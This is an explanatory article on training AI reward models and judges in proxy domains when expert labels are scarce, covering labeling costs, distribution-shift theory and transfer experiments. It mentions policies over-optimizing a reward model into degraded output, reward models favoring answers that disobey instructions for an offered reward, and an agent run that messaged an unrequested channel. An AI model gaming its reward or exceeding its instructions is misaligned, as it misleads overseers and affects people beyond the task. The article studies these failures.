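# Training AI judgment on neighboring domains when high-stakes labels are scarce

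## Why developers train on one domain to get judgment in another

Companies that build language models shape much of their models' behavior with human judgments of quality. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to produce the better kind of answer. The method suits ordinary tasks because almost any careful reader can tell in a minute or two which of two summaries or cover letters is better.

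Good labels are harder to get in medicine, autonomous work with software tools, and dangerous knowledge. A developer may want a model to advise a patient with chest pain, reorganize a company's files unsupervised, or decide how much to explain about a virus. Few people can judge these cases well, their time is expensive, and in biology the examples themselves can be hazardous. Developers therefore often train on a neighboring domain with plentiful labels and rely on the judgment carrying over. The domain that supplies the training data is called the source domain, or proxy domain, and the one where the developer wants good judgment is called the target domain. Any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is a distribution shift, and some kinds of shift do far more damage than others.

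### From one label to trained behavior

A preference label records that a person or model judged one response to a prompt to be better than another. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) includes a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics and wonders whether it is too late to start. Suppose a labeler reads the post and two summaries of it, then picks the summary that mentions his worry about his age over the one that leaves it out. The label contains the post, the two summaries and her choice, but not her reason for it.

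Developers use labels like this one to train a reward model, which scores any response. *DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build one, which is to take a pretrained language model and replace the final layer, which produces words, with a layer that produces a single number.

The training then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, list among the standard ways to learn from preferences:

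P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives summary A a score of 2.0 and summary B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. If she chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the correction is small. If she chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the two scores in the other direction about four and a half times as hard.

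The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A score therefore ranks a response against others but doesn't guarantee that it is acceptable. Labeling one of two harmful answers as less harmful raises its score in the same way as labeling one of two good answers as better.

The policy is the model that produces the responses and that the developer is trying to improve. In OpenAI's project, the policy wrote a summary of a post, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Training ran for a million episodes, with a penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point. The method is attractive because a labeler's choice about a gymnastics post also affects summaries of posts that no labeler read.

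The reward model is also the weak point, because the policy's training signal comes from it and never directly from the labeler. OpenAI varied the penalty to see how far a policy could be optimized against the reward model before the scores stopped being useful. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones, and further optimization made the summaries worse. One printed sample for the gymnastics post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The reward model had learned from a narrow range of summaries, and its scores meant little outside that range. This happened even though all the posts came from Reddit, so a developer who uses a reward model in another domain may be outside the range from the start.

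### Why labels are scarce where the stakes are high

Training a reward model usually takes many labels, with Nath and colleagues putting the typical dataset at between 20,000 and more than 200,000 comparisons. They consider that effort justified if one reward model can serve every task, but often it can't, because invented detail is welcome in creative writing and a fault in question answering. For summaries of product reviews, they managed with 940 expert labels because they gave the reward model seven features chosen with domain experts, such as conciseness and coverage of opinions, instead of the raw text. This approach requires experts who can list in advance everything that matters, which is much easier for product reviews than for a patient's symptoms.

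Labels for general chat are cheap. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from general preference data, spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70.

**Medicine.** *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 103,575 queries from public preference collections, each with a pair of candidate answers. Only 7,034 of the queries (under 7 percent) were medical. The original labels mostly reflected the views of ordinary users, so the team had three physicians relabel each medical pair and had physicians revise a rubric (a written list of criteria for scoring a response) for each one. The work took 111 physicians 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80, a little over $2 per example.

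That bill is manageable, but it assumes $24 an hour, which is low for a US physician, and the 7,034 examples have to cover everything from emergency triage to insurance paperwork. Judgments that take longer cost more. The medical experts who checked health claims for *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) needed about 20 minutes per claim at $22 to $35 an hour, and finding five of them took four weeks and 117 applications. Clinicians also often split two to one over the same pair of answers, so one clinician's label is an unreliable measure of clinical judgment, and a careful project pays for several labels per pair.

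**Agents.** An agent takes actions with tools over many steps, so judging it means judging a trajectory, which consists of the instruction and the full sequence of screens and actions. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators record and then review 850 trajectories of desktop work. Each took 7.15 staff hours, 4.00 for recording and the rest for review. The median item in the finished benchmark has 121 steps.

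A reviewer cannot save this time by checking only the end of the run. In one 115-step recording, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but partway through a pentagon appears instead. The later recoloring and export follow the instruction exactly, and the result looks finished. In another case, the requested project update gets done, but a message goes to a company-wide channel that the instruction never called for. Claude Opus 4.7 judged that run a success. The best of the eleven AI judges that Lù and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5, scored 80.9 percent on the harder part of the benchmark. This score averages accuracy on successes and on failures, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50. Using a model to label runs therefore saves hours but introduces the kind of errors that matter.

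*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) measures the delay by having annotators mark the step that caused a failure and the later step, if any, at which the agent first recognizes that something went wrong. The latency is the number of steps between the two. When second annotators independently labeled a sample of the runs, they agreed on whether the task was fully complete in 89 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the agent. So the shortage here has a different cause from the one in medicine. People mostly agree on whether an agent finished the job once they have read the whole record, but reading it takes a lot of time. The three-way annotation and checking behind *OSReward* (2026), another benchmark for judges of computer use, took roughly 800 human hours.

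**Dangerous knowledge.** The risk of producing labels is a bigger problem here than the cost. A preference label compares two responses, and to teach a model anything about the boundary, at least one of them may have to contain the material the developer wants to keep out of circulation. Someone must write that material or get a model to write it, and someone qualified must read it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how few people are qualified. Most expert red teamers, who attack a model's safeguards to find gaps, lack the biology to judge whether an output is harmful, and most biologists have no experience breaking models. OpenAI pairs the two for its most sophisticated tests.

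The published figures here are for test questions, which are easier to produce than preference labels. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) contains 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost over $200,000, or about $48 a question. Even so, the benchmark is itself a proxy, because its makers removed sensitive and export-controlled information and wrote about precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous knowledge. SecureBio, a Boston nonprofit that works on biological threats, asked contributors to a laboratory-skills test to have at least a year of graduate-level lab research. It keeps the questions away from model developers because a good test of dangerous skill could also serve as training material. For the long-form biology questions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wrote questions and rubrics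 with a specialist firm, Gryphon Scientific, then had another model grade the answers and checked that grader against a trusted biosecurity expert.

### Where the substitute enters

"Training on a neighboring domain" can mean three things, depending on which part of the process uses the substitute data. The three fail in different ways, and a single project can involve all of them.

Developers may use data from the substitute domain to train the reward model. The policy then works on target tasks, but its scores come from a model that learned what "better" means somewhere else. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) fills a shortage of training data with recorded human demonstrations and with runs by 30 agents on 361 tasks that a script can check. The hope is that a reward model trained on checkable tasks will also recognize success where no script exists. Lin and colleagues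 took a reward model trained on general preferences and averaged its parameters with those of a language model specialized in mathematics. This raised its accuracy at picking the better answer on the mathematics part of a standard test from 68.2 to 85.2 percent, without further training on mathematical preference labels. They tested this only on mathematics and code, not on medicine or law. The danger is that the policy will learn the reward model's errors. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores because chat users preferred them, training will make the policy more confident with patients.

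The substitute may instead be a set of good responses that the developer trains the policy to imitate, with no reward model in between. Lyu and colleagues tried this before they turned to rubrics. They split HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with a rubric for each, into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 held-out ones. GPT-5.1, which could see the rubrics and a clinician's ideal answer, wrote three responses to each training question, and the researchers trained a small model on the resulting 9,000 examples. Its score on the training questions rose from 41.3 to about 52 percent, but its score on the held-out questions went up and down without lasting improvement. The policy had learned answers to particular questions, and these were of little use even on other questions from the same benchmark. This was one small model and one training recipe, so the result does not show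 that imitation fails in general.

The substitute may also be the set of tasks on which rewards are computed. Even with a sound grader, the policy may get no practice on the cases that matter. Exam questions are the standard example in medicine because they are easy to score, but they leave out much of what a consultation demands, such as clear communication and attention to safety. Lyu and colleagues fault an earlier project, RaR-Medicine, for concentrating on them. They instead distilled the physicians' rubrics into 119 general principles and had GPT-5.1 turn the relevant ones into scorable criteria for 16,872 further medical questions, so physicians didn't have to write rubrics for those questions. This widens the range of practice, but only to cases found in two public question collections.

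### From Reddit posts to news articles

OpenAI's 2020 summarization project is an early case in which such a substitution worked. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to compare summaries of Reddit posts and paid them by the hour so that they had no reason to rush. All of the human data and reinforcement learning used Reddit. On Reddit, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. In 70 percent of comparisons, labelers preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the posters themselves. Correcting for length lowered the figure to 65 percent, since labelers liked longer summaries and the model had learned to write them.

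OpenAI then tested the same models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without training them further. The articles were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7, and when length was controlled for, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries scored higher than the dataset's human-written reference summaries. The policy's skill at writing summaries that people like had transferred. OpenAI concluded that the models had learned something general about summarizing text.

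The transfer succeeded, but the test was fairly easy. The models had read news articles during pretraining, so only the feedback came from a different domain. The reference summaries set a modest standard, and OpenAI acknowledged that they were not of the highest possible quality. Comparing the model's summaries with them also doesn't show how much better the model would have done with preference labels on news. Finally, labelers could judge whether the transfer had worked by reading an article and its summary, without a specialist's help.

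The Reddit and news tasks had much in common, above all the idea of what a good summary is. OpenAI said that idea was fairly straightforward to settle, but warned that tasks on which people disagree would need significant care. Chat users may prefer different medical answers than a cardiologist would, and a model that declines a harmful request in conversation may not stop halfway through a task when the next step would delete someone's records. Developers therefore need to know what two domains must share for judgment to carry over.

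## When theory says judgment should transfer

Statisticians describe a domain by how often each case comes up and which judgment is right for it. Here a case x is a prompt with two candidate responses, and y is the preference label. The source domain has a frequency p_S(x) for each case and a probability p_S(y | x) that a given response is the better one. The target domain has its own versions, p_T(x) and p_T(y | x). Whether judgment transfers depends on which of these differ between the domains, and by how much.

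### Three kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, some cases are more common in one domain than in the other (p_T(x) ≠ p_S(x)), but the right answer to every case stays the same (p_T(y | x) = p_S(y | x)). For example, chest pain accounts for a larger share of the questions to a hospital's advice line than to a general chatbot, but the better of two answers about chest pain is the same in both places.

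In a labeling-rule shift, the same case deserves different judgments in the two domains, so p_T(y | x) ≠ p_S(y | x) for at least some x. For example, when a parent asks about a baby's fever, chat users may pick the reassuring answer, while a pediatrician picks the one that starts with a question about the baby's age, because a fever in a newborn can be an emergency.

A coverage gap is a set of cases A with p_T(A) > 0 and p_S(A) = 0, or so close to 0 that almost no labels fall in A. A developer creates one by filtering every mention of overdose out of the chat data and then using the resulting reward model for a poison-control line.

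Hospitals already see such shifts in simpler prediction models. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes how an updated screening procedure can leave a model with fewer of the laboratory values it relies on, which is a covariate shift. COVID-19 caused a worse problem for models of hospital occupancy, because the relationship they had learned no longer held once people with mild illness stayed away and admissions shifted toward high-risk patients.

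Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a labeling-rule shift depends on what x records. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the requirement that the right answers stay fixed, because an unmeasured factor can change both the patients and their outcomes. If the message omits the baby's age, moving from general chat to a maternity ward changes the right answer to the same words, even though clinicians' judgments are the same. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, add that no statistical test can verify that a shift is purely a covariate shift, so a developer who relies on this has to assume it.

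### Importance weighting

Suppose an AI judge picks the better of two medical answers 90 percent of the time on routine cases and 60 percent of the time on emergencies. Emergencies make up 10 percent of the source data and 60 percent of the target data, and the rest are routine cases.

source accuracy = 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.87

target accuracy = 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.72

The judge performs just as well on each kind of case as before. The generalization gap (source performance minus target performance) is 15 points, and all of it comes from the change in the mix of cases.

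A developer who knows the target mix can predict the 72 percent from source labels alone. Write a(x) for the judge's accuracy on case x. Then:

target accuracy = Σ p_T(x) · a(x)

= Σ p_S(x) · [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · a(x)

= the average over source cases of w(x) · a(x), where w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

The second line only multiplies and divides by p_S(x). This is importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Routine cases get a weight of 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44, and emergencies get 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The weighted source accuracy is 0.9 × 0.44 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 6 × 0.60, which is again 0.72. Training can use the same weights, so that a mistake on an emergency counts 13.5 times as much as one on a routine case.

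Weighting the labels this way adds noise, because 100 emergencies out of 1,000 source labels now carry 60 percent of the weight. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use (Σw)² / (n Σw²) to measure the effective share of the sample. In this example it is 26 percent, so the 1,000 labels are as informative as about 265 labels drawn from the target. If emergencies made up only 1 percent of the source, each would have a weight of 60, and the 1,000 labels would be as informative as about 28. Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that describing each case by more features can never raise this share in the limit of large samples. This is a problem for text, where a case has a great many features and nobody knows the true frequency of a prompt.

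The derivation relied on two conditions, and breaking either one invalidates the estimate. One is that every target case must have some chance of appearing in the source, because the derivation divided by p_S(x). If the source contains no emergencies, their weight becomes 0.6 / 0, which is undefined. The judge now scores 90 percent on the source. Its target accuracy is 0.36 + 0.6a, where a is its accuracy on emergencies. The source labels give no information about a, so the target accuracy could be anywhere from 36 to 96 percent. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the general situation when the source misses part of the target. The data then determine only a range. Its width depends on what the analyst is willing to assume, and collecting more source data doesn't reduce it to a single value.

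The derivation also used the same a(x) for both domains, which requires the right answers to be the same in both. Suppose clinicians would reverse the source labelers' choice on 30 percent of the emergency pairs. The weighted estimate would still be 72 percent, because it uses the labelers' choices. If the judge agreed with the labelers on all the reversed pairs, its accuracy on emergencies by the clinicians' standard is 30 percent, and its target accuracy is 54 percent. If it disagreed with the labelers on all of them, its target accuracy is 90 percent. Collecting more source labels would make the developer more certain of the 72 percent estimate without correcting the error.

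The weights are much less stable for agents, because each case is a whole run of actions and a run's weight is the product of its step weights. Chen and colleagues show that if the step weights are independent and follow the same distribution, the average squared weight of a run is the one-step average raised to the power of the number of steps. A one-step value of 1.05 reflects a mild mismatch and reduces the effective sample size by about 5 percent. Over 121 steps, the median length in the AgentHorizon benchmark, the value grows to about 366, so 1,000 labeled runs give an effective sample size of less than three. If the target agent can take even one action that the source agents never take, the weight for whole runs is undefined.

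### The Ben-David bound

Importance weighting fails when the right answers change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allow them to change and ask how bad the target error can get. For any rule h that the learner might choose from a class of possible rules:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The full theorem adds a term for estimating d from a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.

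ε_S(h) is the source error, which is 0.13 for the judge above. Source labels are enough to measure it.

For any two rules in the class, the share of cases on which they disagree can differ between source and target. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of rules. If two rules disagree on all the emergencies and nothing else, the difference for that pair is 0.5, because emergencies make up 10 percent of the source and 60 percent of the target, so d is at least 1.0. Differences between the domains that don't affect any rule's output don't count. A classifier trained to tell source cases from target cases gives an approximation of d without labels, and some label-free tests for shift are based on this.

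λ is the error of the best single rule for both domains, added up over the two. If the best compromise makes mistakes on 3 percent of source cases and 7 percent of target cases, λ is 0.10. The bound on the judge's target error is then 0.13 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.73. Its real target error is 0.28, and a coin flip would get 0.50. So the guarantee is true and useless as a number, and its value lies in showing what can go wrong.

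To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint rule. On target cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

A labeling-rule shift affects λ. Suppose the source and target contain identical cases, so d is zero, but clinicians reverse the chat users' choice on 20 percent of them. Any rule is wrong on each of those cases in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 0.20 however good the model is.

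Nobody can compute λ from source labels and unlabeled target cases, because one of its two terms is the error of h* on the target, which takes target labels to measure. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that with enough target labels to estimate λ well, there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. In their own experiments on Amazon reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible because one good rule probably exists for all products, which is to count positive words in a product's favor and negative words against it. That is plausible for books and kitchen goods, but it is much harder to name a rule that serves both chat users and emergency physicians.

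Later work has mostly reformulated the problem rather than solved it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with the distance between the two domains' labeling rules, which is easier to interpret but still requires target labels to measure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same parts across the literature: a source error, a divergence, and a term that cannot be estimated.

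### Two worlds that look the same

A better algorithm can't make up for the missing term. Suppose patients at two hospitals send the same messages, with the same pairs of candidate answers, but clinicians at one hospital always prefer the answer that clinicians at the other reject. A developer has labels from general chat and unlabeled messages from one of the hospitals, but doesn't know which one. The developer's data would be the same in either case, so any given algorithm would produce the same judge. If that judge agrees with the first hospital's clinicians 80 percent of the time, it agrees with the second's 20 percent of the time. The two error rates always add up to 1, so the judge does no better than chance for at least one of the hospitals.

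Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their simplest construction puts source cases at odd-numbered positions along a line and target cases at even-numbered positions. The source labels are all 0. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and nothing in the data shows which. If the points are packed closely enough, the divergence is arbitrarily small, since the rules they consider can't separate odd positions from even ones. Covariate shift also holds, because no case appears in both domains, so no case gets two different labels. Yet for any algorithm, there is a choice of target labels that gives it at least a 50 percent chance of producing a judge that is wrong on at least half of the target cases.

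A matching proof shows that a small λ doesn't guarantee success when the divergence is large. A small λ and a small divergence together do guarantee it. Assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing to that guarantee, and the assumption can't replace either condition, which is surprising given how much of the field's work relies on it.

In two of their examples, the developer sees the same data and reweighting looks right, but it helps in one and hurts in the other. Cases lie on a scale from 0 to 1. In the source, the correct label is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The target contains only cases above 0.9. The judge must use a single cutoff, with label 1 below it and 0 above. Trained on the unweighted source, the judge puts the cutoff at 0.7 and mislabels the small group of source cases above 0.9. With reweighting, only that group counts in training, so the judge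 learns to label those cases 1. If the target labels match the source labels, reweighting reduces the target error from 100 percent to nearly zero. If clinicians apply the opposite rule above 0.9, reweighting raises the error from zero to nearly 100 percent.

Transfer can still work, as it did in OpenAI's move from Reddit to news, but some knowledge about the labels has to come from outside the source labels and the unlabeled target cases. A developer may have good reasons to think that two domains share a standard, or may collect a few target labels, which some practical adaptation methods are designed to use.

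### Margin and connectivity

The results so far treat the judge as a classifier. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula and finds that two properties govern how well these models rank new responses.

The margin is the difference between the true scores of two responses. The reward model ranks a pair correctly as long as its estimate of the margin is off by less than the margin itself, so pairs with close scores leave less room for error. If the true scores are 3 and 1, for example, the margin is 2, and the ranking is correct as long as the estimate is off by less than 2.

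Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test. For any two scoring functions, we can divide how much they differ on the training comparisons by how much they differ on test responses. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of functions the model could represent. Suppose every training pair contrasts a polite answer with a rude one, and both give the same drug dose. Two reward models could score politeness the same way and doses completely differently, and both would fit the training labels equally well. Connectivity to a test about doses would then be close to zero. This resembles the two-worlds problem but is milder, because the ambiguity is limited to what the comparisons leave open.

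Pukdee and colleagues combine the two in a guarantee that holds with high probability for every threshold k > 0:

accuracy ≥ P(|margin| ≥ k) − C / (k² × connectivity)

C shrinks with more training data and grows with a more flexible model. Suppose 90 percent of test pairs have a margin of at least 1 and C is 0.1. With a connectivity of 1, the guarantee is 0.90 − 0.10 = 80 percent. With a connectivity of 0.5 it falls to 70 percent, and with 0.1 it is below zero, so it is uninformative.

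They then tested the idea on real data with four reward models, each a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each one on 10,000 preference pairs from a different dataset, tested all four on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instruction-following, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
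|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasize safety comparisons, produced larger margins than SHP but had much lower connectivity to the general test, and their reward models did worse. SHP had the highest connectivity, but its reward model still did worse than the one trained on UltraFeedback, which had larger margins. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both large margins and high connectivity.

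The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are weak evidence. UltraFeedback's first place is unsurprising because the test cases also came from it. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and did slightly better. The test labels came from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, so "accuracy" here means agreement with another reward model. In the synthetic experiments, where the true scores were known, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't ensure good accuracy.

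The theorem also assumes that the training labels follow the same true scores as the test. A connectivity check can therefore find a coverage gap, but it can't show whether clinicians would score the answers differently. A developer can compute connectivity from data, but the true margins depend on the scores the reward model is supposed to learn.

### How far this applies to language models

For neural networks, bounds of this kind seldom give a usable number. Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 of them and found that none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. They computed four themselves on image tasks, including one with chest X-rays. For that task, the source data was one large X-ray collection plus 20 percent of a second, and the target was the rest of the second, so source and target overlapped. They also treated the importance weights as known exactly. Even with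 these advantages, all four bounds initially came out above 100 percent error. Some became informative once the researchers used part of the training data to set the starting point of the analysis, and the best bound that needed no target labels was based on importance weighting. A developer trying to fill a gap in a language model's training coverage would have neither that overlap nor known weights.

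The classical theory also leaves out the shift that made OpenAI's over-optimized summaries worse, in which the policy drifts away from the responses the reward model learned from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the alignment analogue of covariate shift. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the resulting error. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model's average error on the policy's output is at most its typical (root-mean-square) error on its training distribution times a coverage factor, the square root of the average squared importance weight. For the routine and emergency mix above, that factor is 1.94, so a typical error of 0.10 could become 0.19. This accounts only for the change in prompts. The change in responses multiplies the bound by another factor, and if that factor were 3,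 the bound would be 0.58. The bound doesn't apply if the policy produces responses that had no chance of appearing in the training data.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) is more encouraging. It proves that, if the data covers the relevant features, the policy's shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data halves it. It also warns that using such guarantees in safety-critical domains could lead people to underestimate alignment errors if the underlying assumptions are wrong.

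Pretraining is the biggest reason to expect better results than the worst case. In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) argue that existing adaptation theory is inadequate for pretrained models, partly because some of its similarity measures become infinite when source and target barely overlap. In their alternative, a pretrained model already contains most of the structure of the target task, and a small added component supplies the rest. For example, a model trained on photographs might need only a simple adjustment to handle clip art. If the added component gets simpler as pretraining grows, the model provably needs fewer target labels. The theorem still requires some target labels, so it doesn't justify training without them.

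Some researchers expect scale to make λ small as well. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), which trains vision-language models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning, drops the term on the grounds that a strong enough model will do well on both tasks. This may be reasonable for geometry, where both tasks have objective answers. When the labels are preferences, a model that can recognize hospital messages by their wording could follow chat users in chat and clinicians in the hospital, which would make λ small even if the two groups disagree. But the same ability lets the model separate the domains almost perfectly, which pushes d toward its maximum of 2. The bound then allows an error of 100 percent, so training on source labels may not find a rule that works in both domains, even if one exists.

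*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), which deals with adapting large models to a particular robot, uses the Ben-David bound only as a "structural analogy", and the same caution seems right for language models. The two-worlds argument holds up better, although pretraining weakens it somewhat. The argument treats both worlds as equally likely, but a model pretrained on medical textbooks has evidence about the right answer in an emergency even if no preference label ever covered one. This evidence helps with coverage gaps but much less with a labeling-rule shift, because the textbooks don't settle whether the reward model should score answers as a cardiologist would or as a worried chat user would. That is determined by the preference labels, which in this case came from the chat users.

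## What reward models learn from their source domain

Several different rules can usually explain the same set of preference labels. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chat comparisons about health, and in every pair the better answer is both more accurate and longer. A reward model that scores accuracy and one that scores length would both get every pair right. But if a patient told a hospital's advice line about crushing chest pain, the model that scores length would score four calm paragraphs about indigestion higher than the correct answer, a short instruction to call an ambulance.

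Learning the length rule is an example of shortcut learning. *DynaCF* (2026) describes shortcuts as correlations that predict the labels in the training data but don't match the intended task. Its examples for reward models include length, formatting, confident wording and template-like phrases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives another example, exclamation marks, as in "Sure!"

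Real data usually includes some pairs in which the better answer is shorter, and these can correct a reward model's rule that longer answers are better. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Very early in training, the model picked the answer with more votes 82 percent of the time when that answer was longer but only 57 percent when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed about level on the pairs where the longer answer had more votes, and rose slowly on the others, with the logarithm of the amount of data. So the model learned the length rule almost at once and spent most of its training learning the exceptions. A model trained on a source domain with few exceptions is likely to keep the rule.

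### From Python to US history

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually broad test of which rules reward models learn. Checking transfer requires labels from the target domain, so the team built 69 distribution shifts for which they had those labels. They used LLaMA models with up to 30 billion parameters, which are now several generations old, and trained them on about 650 pairs at a time.

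Some of the results looked remarkably good. After training only on Python programming instructions, the largest model picked the better answer to US history questions 84 percent of the time (an appendix gives 90 percent). To put such figures in context, Clymer and colleagues defined a measure called elicitation:

elicitation = target accuracy after training on the source / target accuracy after training on the target

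The denominator of the elicitation ratio estimates the model's capability. A model that saw little Spanish in pretraining may judge Spanish answers badly whatever source data it is trained on, and elicitation is meant to distinguish this lack of capability from a failure of transfer. Elicitation from Python to history was 87 percent, which implies that a model trained on history would score about 97 percent.

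The same kind of Python-trained model scored 58.8 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Training on TruthfulQA gave 93.9 percent, so elicitation was 0.588 / 0.939, or 63 percent. A coin flip would get 0.50 / 0.939, or 53 percent, so the result is weaker than it sounds. Calculating elicitation also requires labels from the target domain, so a developer can do it in a practice domain but not in one where labels are missing.

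| Source → target | Accuracy after source training | Accuracy after target training | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python → US history | 84% | about 97% | 87% |
| Visual puzzles → sycophancy test | 94.4% | 96.8% | 98% |
| Python → TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 93.9% | 63% |
| Math → offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% | 50% |
| Python → requests for wrong answers | 42.4% | 95.2% | 45% |
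| Visual puzzles → trick reasoning questions | 13.2% | 100% | 13% |

The low scores come from targets that the team designed to separate following instructions from behavior that usually goes with it. In one simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, but the prompt mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher. They also scored accurate answers above inaccurate ones when the instruction was to give an inaccurate one. The 13.2 percent on trick questions is far below chance, so the model consistently favored the mistake a hurried person would make. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to recognize the kind of person who writes internet text, and that good results, such as the transfer from Python to history, were misleading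 evidence that they had learned to judge instruction-following.

### The influence of pretraining

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Before any preference training, a model can already judge which of two answers is better by picking the one with lower perplexity. This works better than one might expect because there are many more ways to get an answer wrong than right, which tends to make wrong answers harder to predict. In the source data for large shifts that were not designed as traps, this rule picked the better answer 78 percent of the time.

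The trained reward models behaved much like this untrained perplexity rule. Across the 69 shifts, the 30-billion-parameter model picked the right answer in 66 percent of target pairs and agreed with the rule in 70 percent. Its accuracy on a target correlated strongly with the rule's accuracy (r = 0.7) and hardly at all with the accuracy achievable by training on that target (r below 0.07). Part of the success on US history may therefore come from pretraining and owe little to the Python labels.

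It is less clear why the reward models agree with perplexity. If they had learned perplexity as a shortcut during training, the agreement should have been strongest where perplexity best predicted the source labels, but that relationship was weak (r = 0.2). When Clymer and colleagues trained on sources where the perplexity rule was usually wrong, the correlation on the targets disappeared but didn't reverse. They suggest that features common in pretraining data, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, are easier for models to learn, though they say their evidence is weak.

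*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that pretraining affects which rule a reward model learns. It describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data but built on different language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two on words about achievement and words about relationships narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Scores for single words are a limited test of judgment, but because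 the labels were the same, the remaining difference has to come from the base model.

The training method matters too. Clymer and colleagues collected their 15 hardest shifts into a benchmark and compared seven methods. In one shift, the better answer is always shorter in the source data and longer in the target data. Standard fine-tuning averaged 94 percent across the benchmark on data like its training data, but it got almost every target pair in this shift wrong. Mass Mean Shift, the best method overall, finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates good answers from bad ones and uses it to score new answers. With the same labels, it got roughly 60 percent of those target pairs right, but it scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

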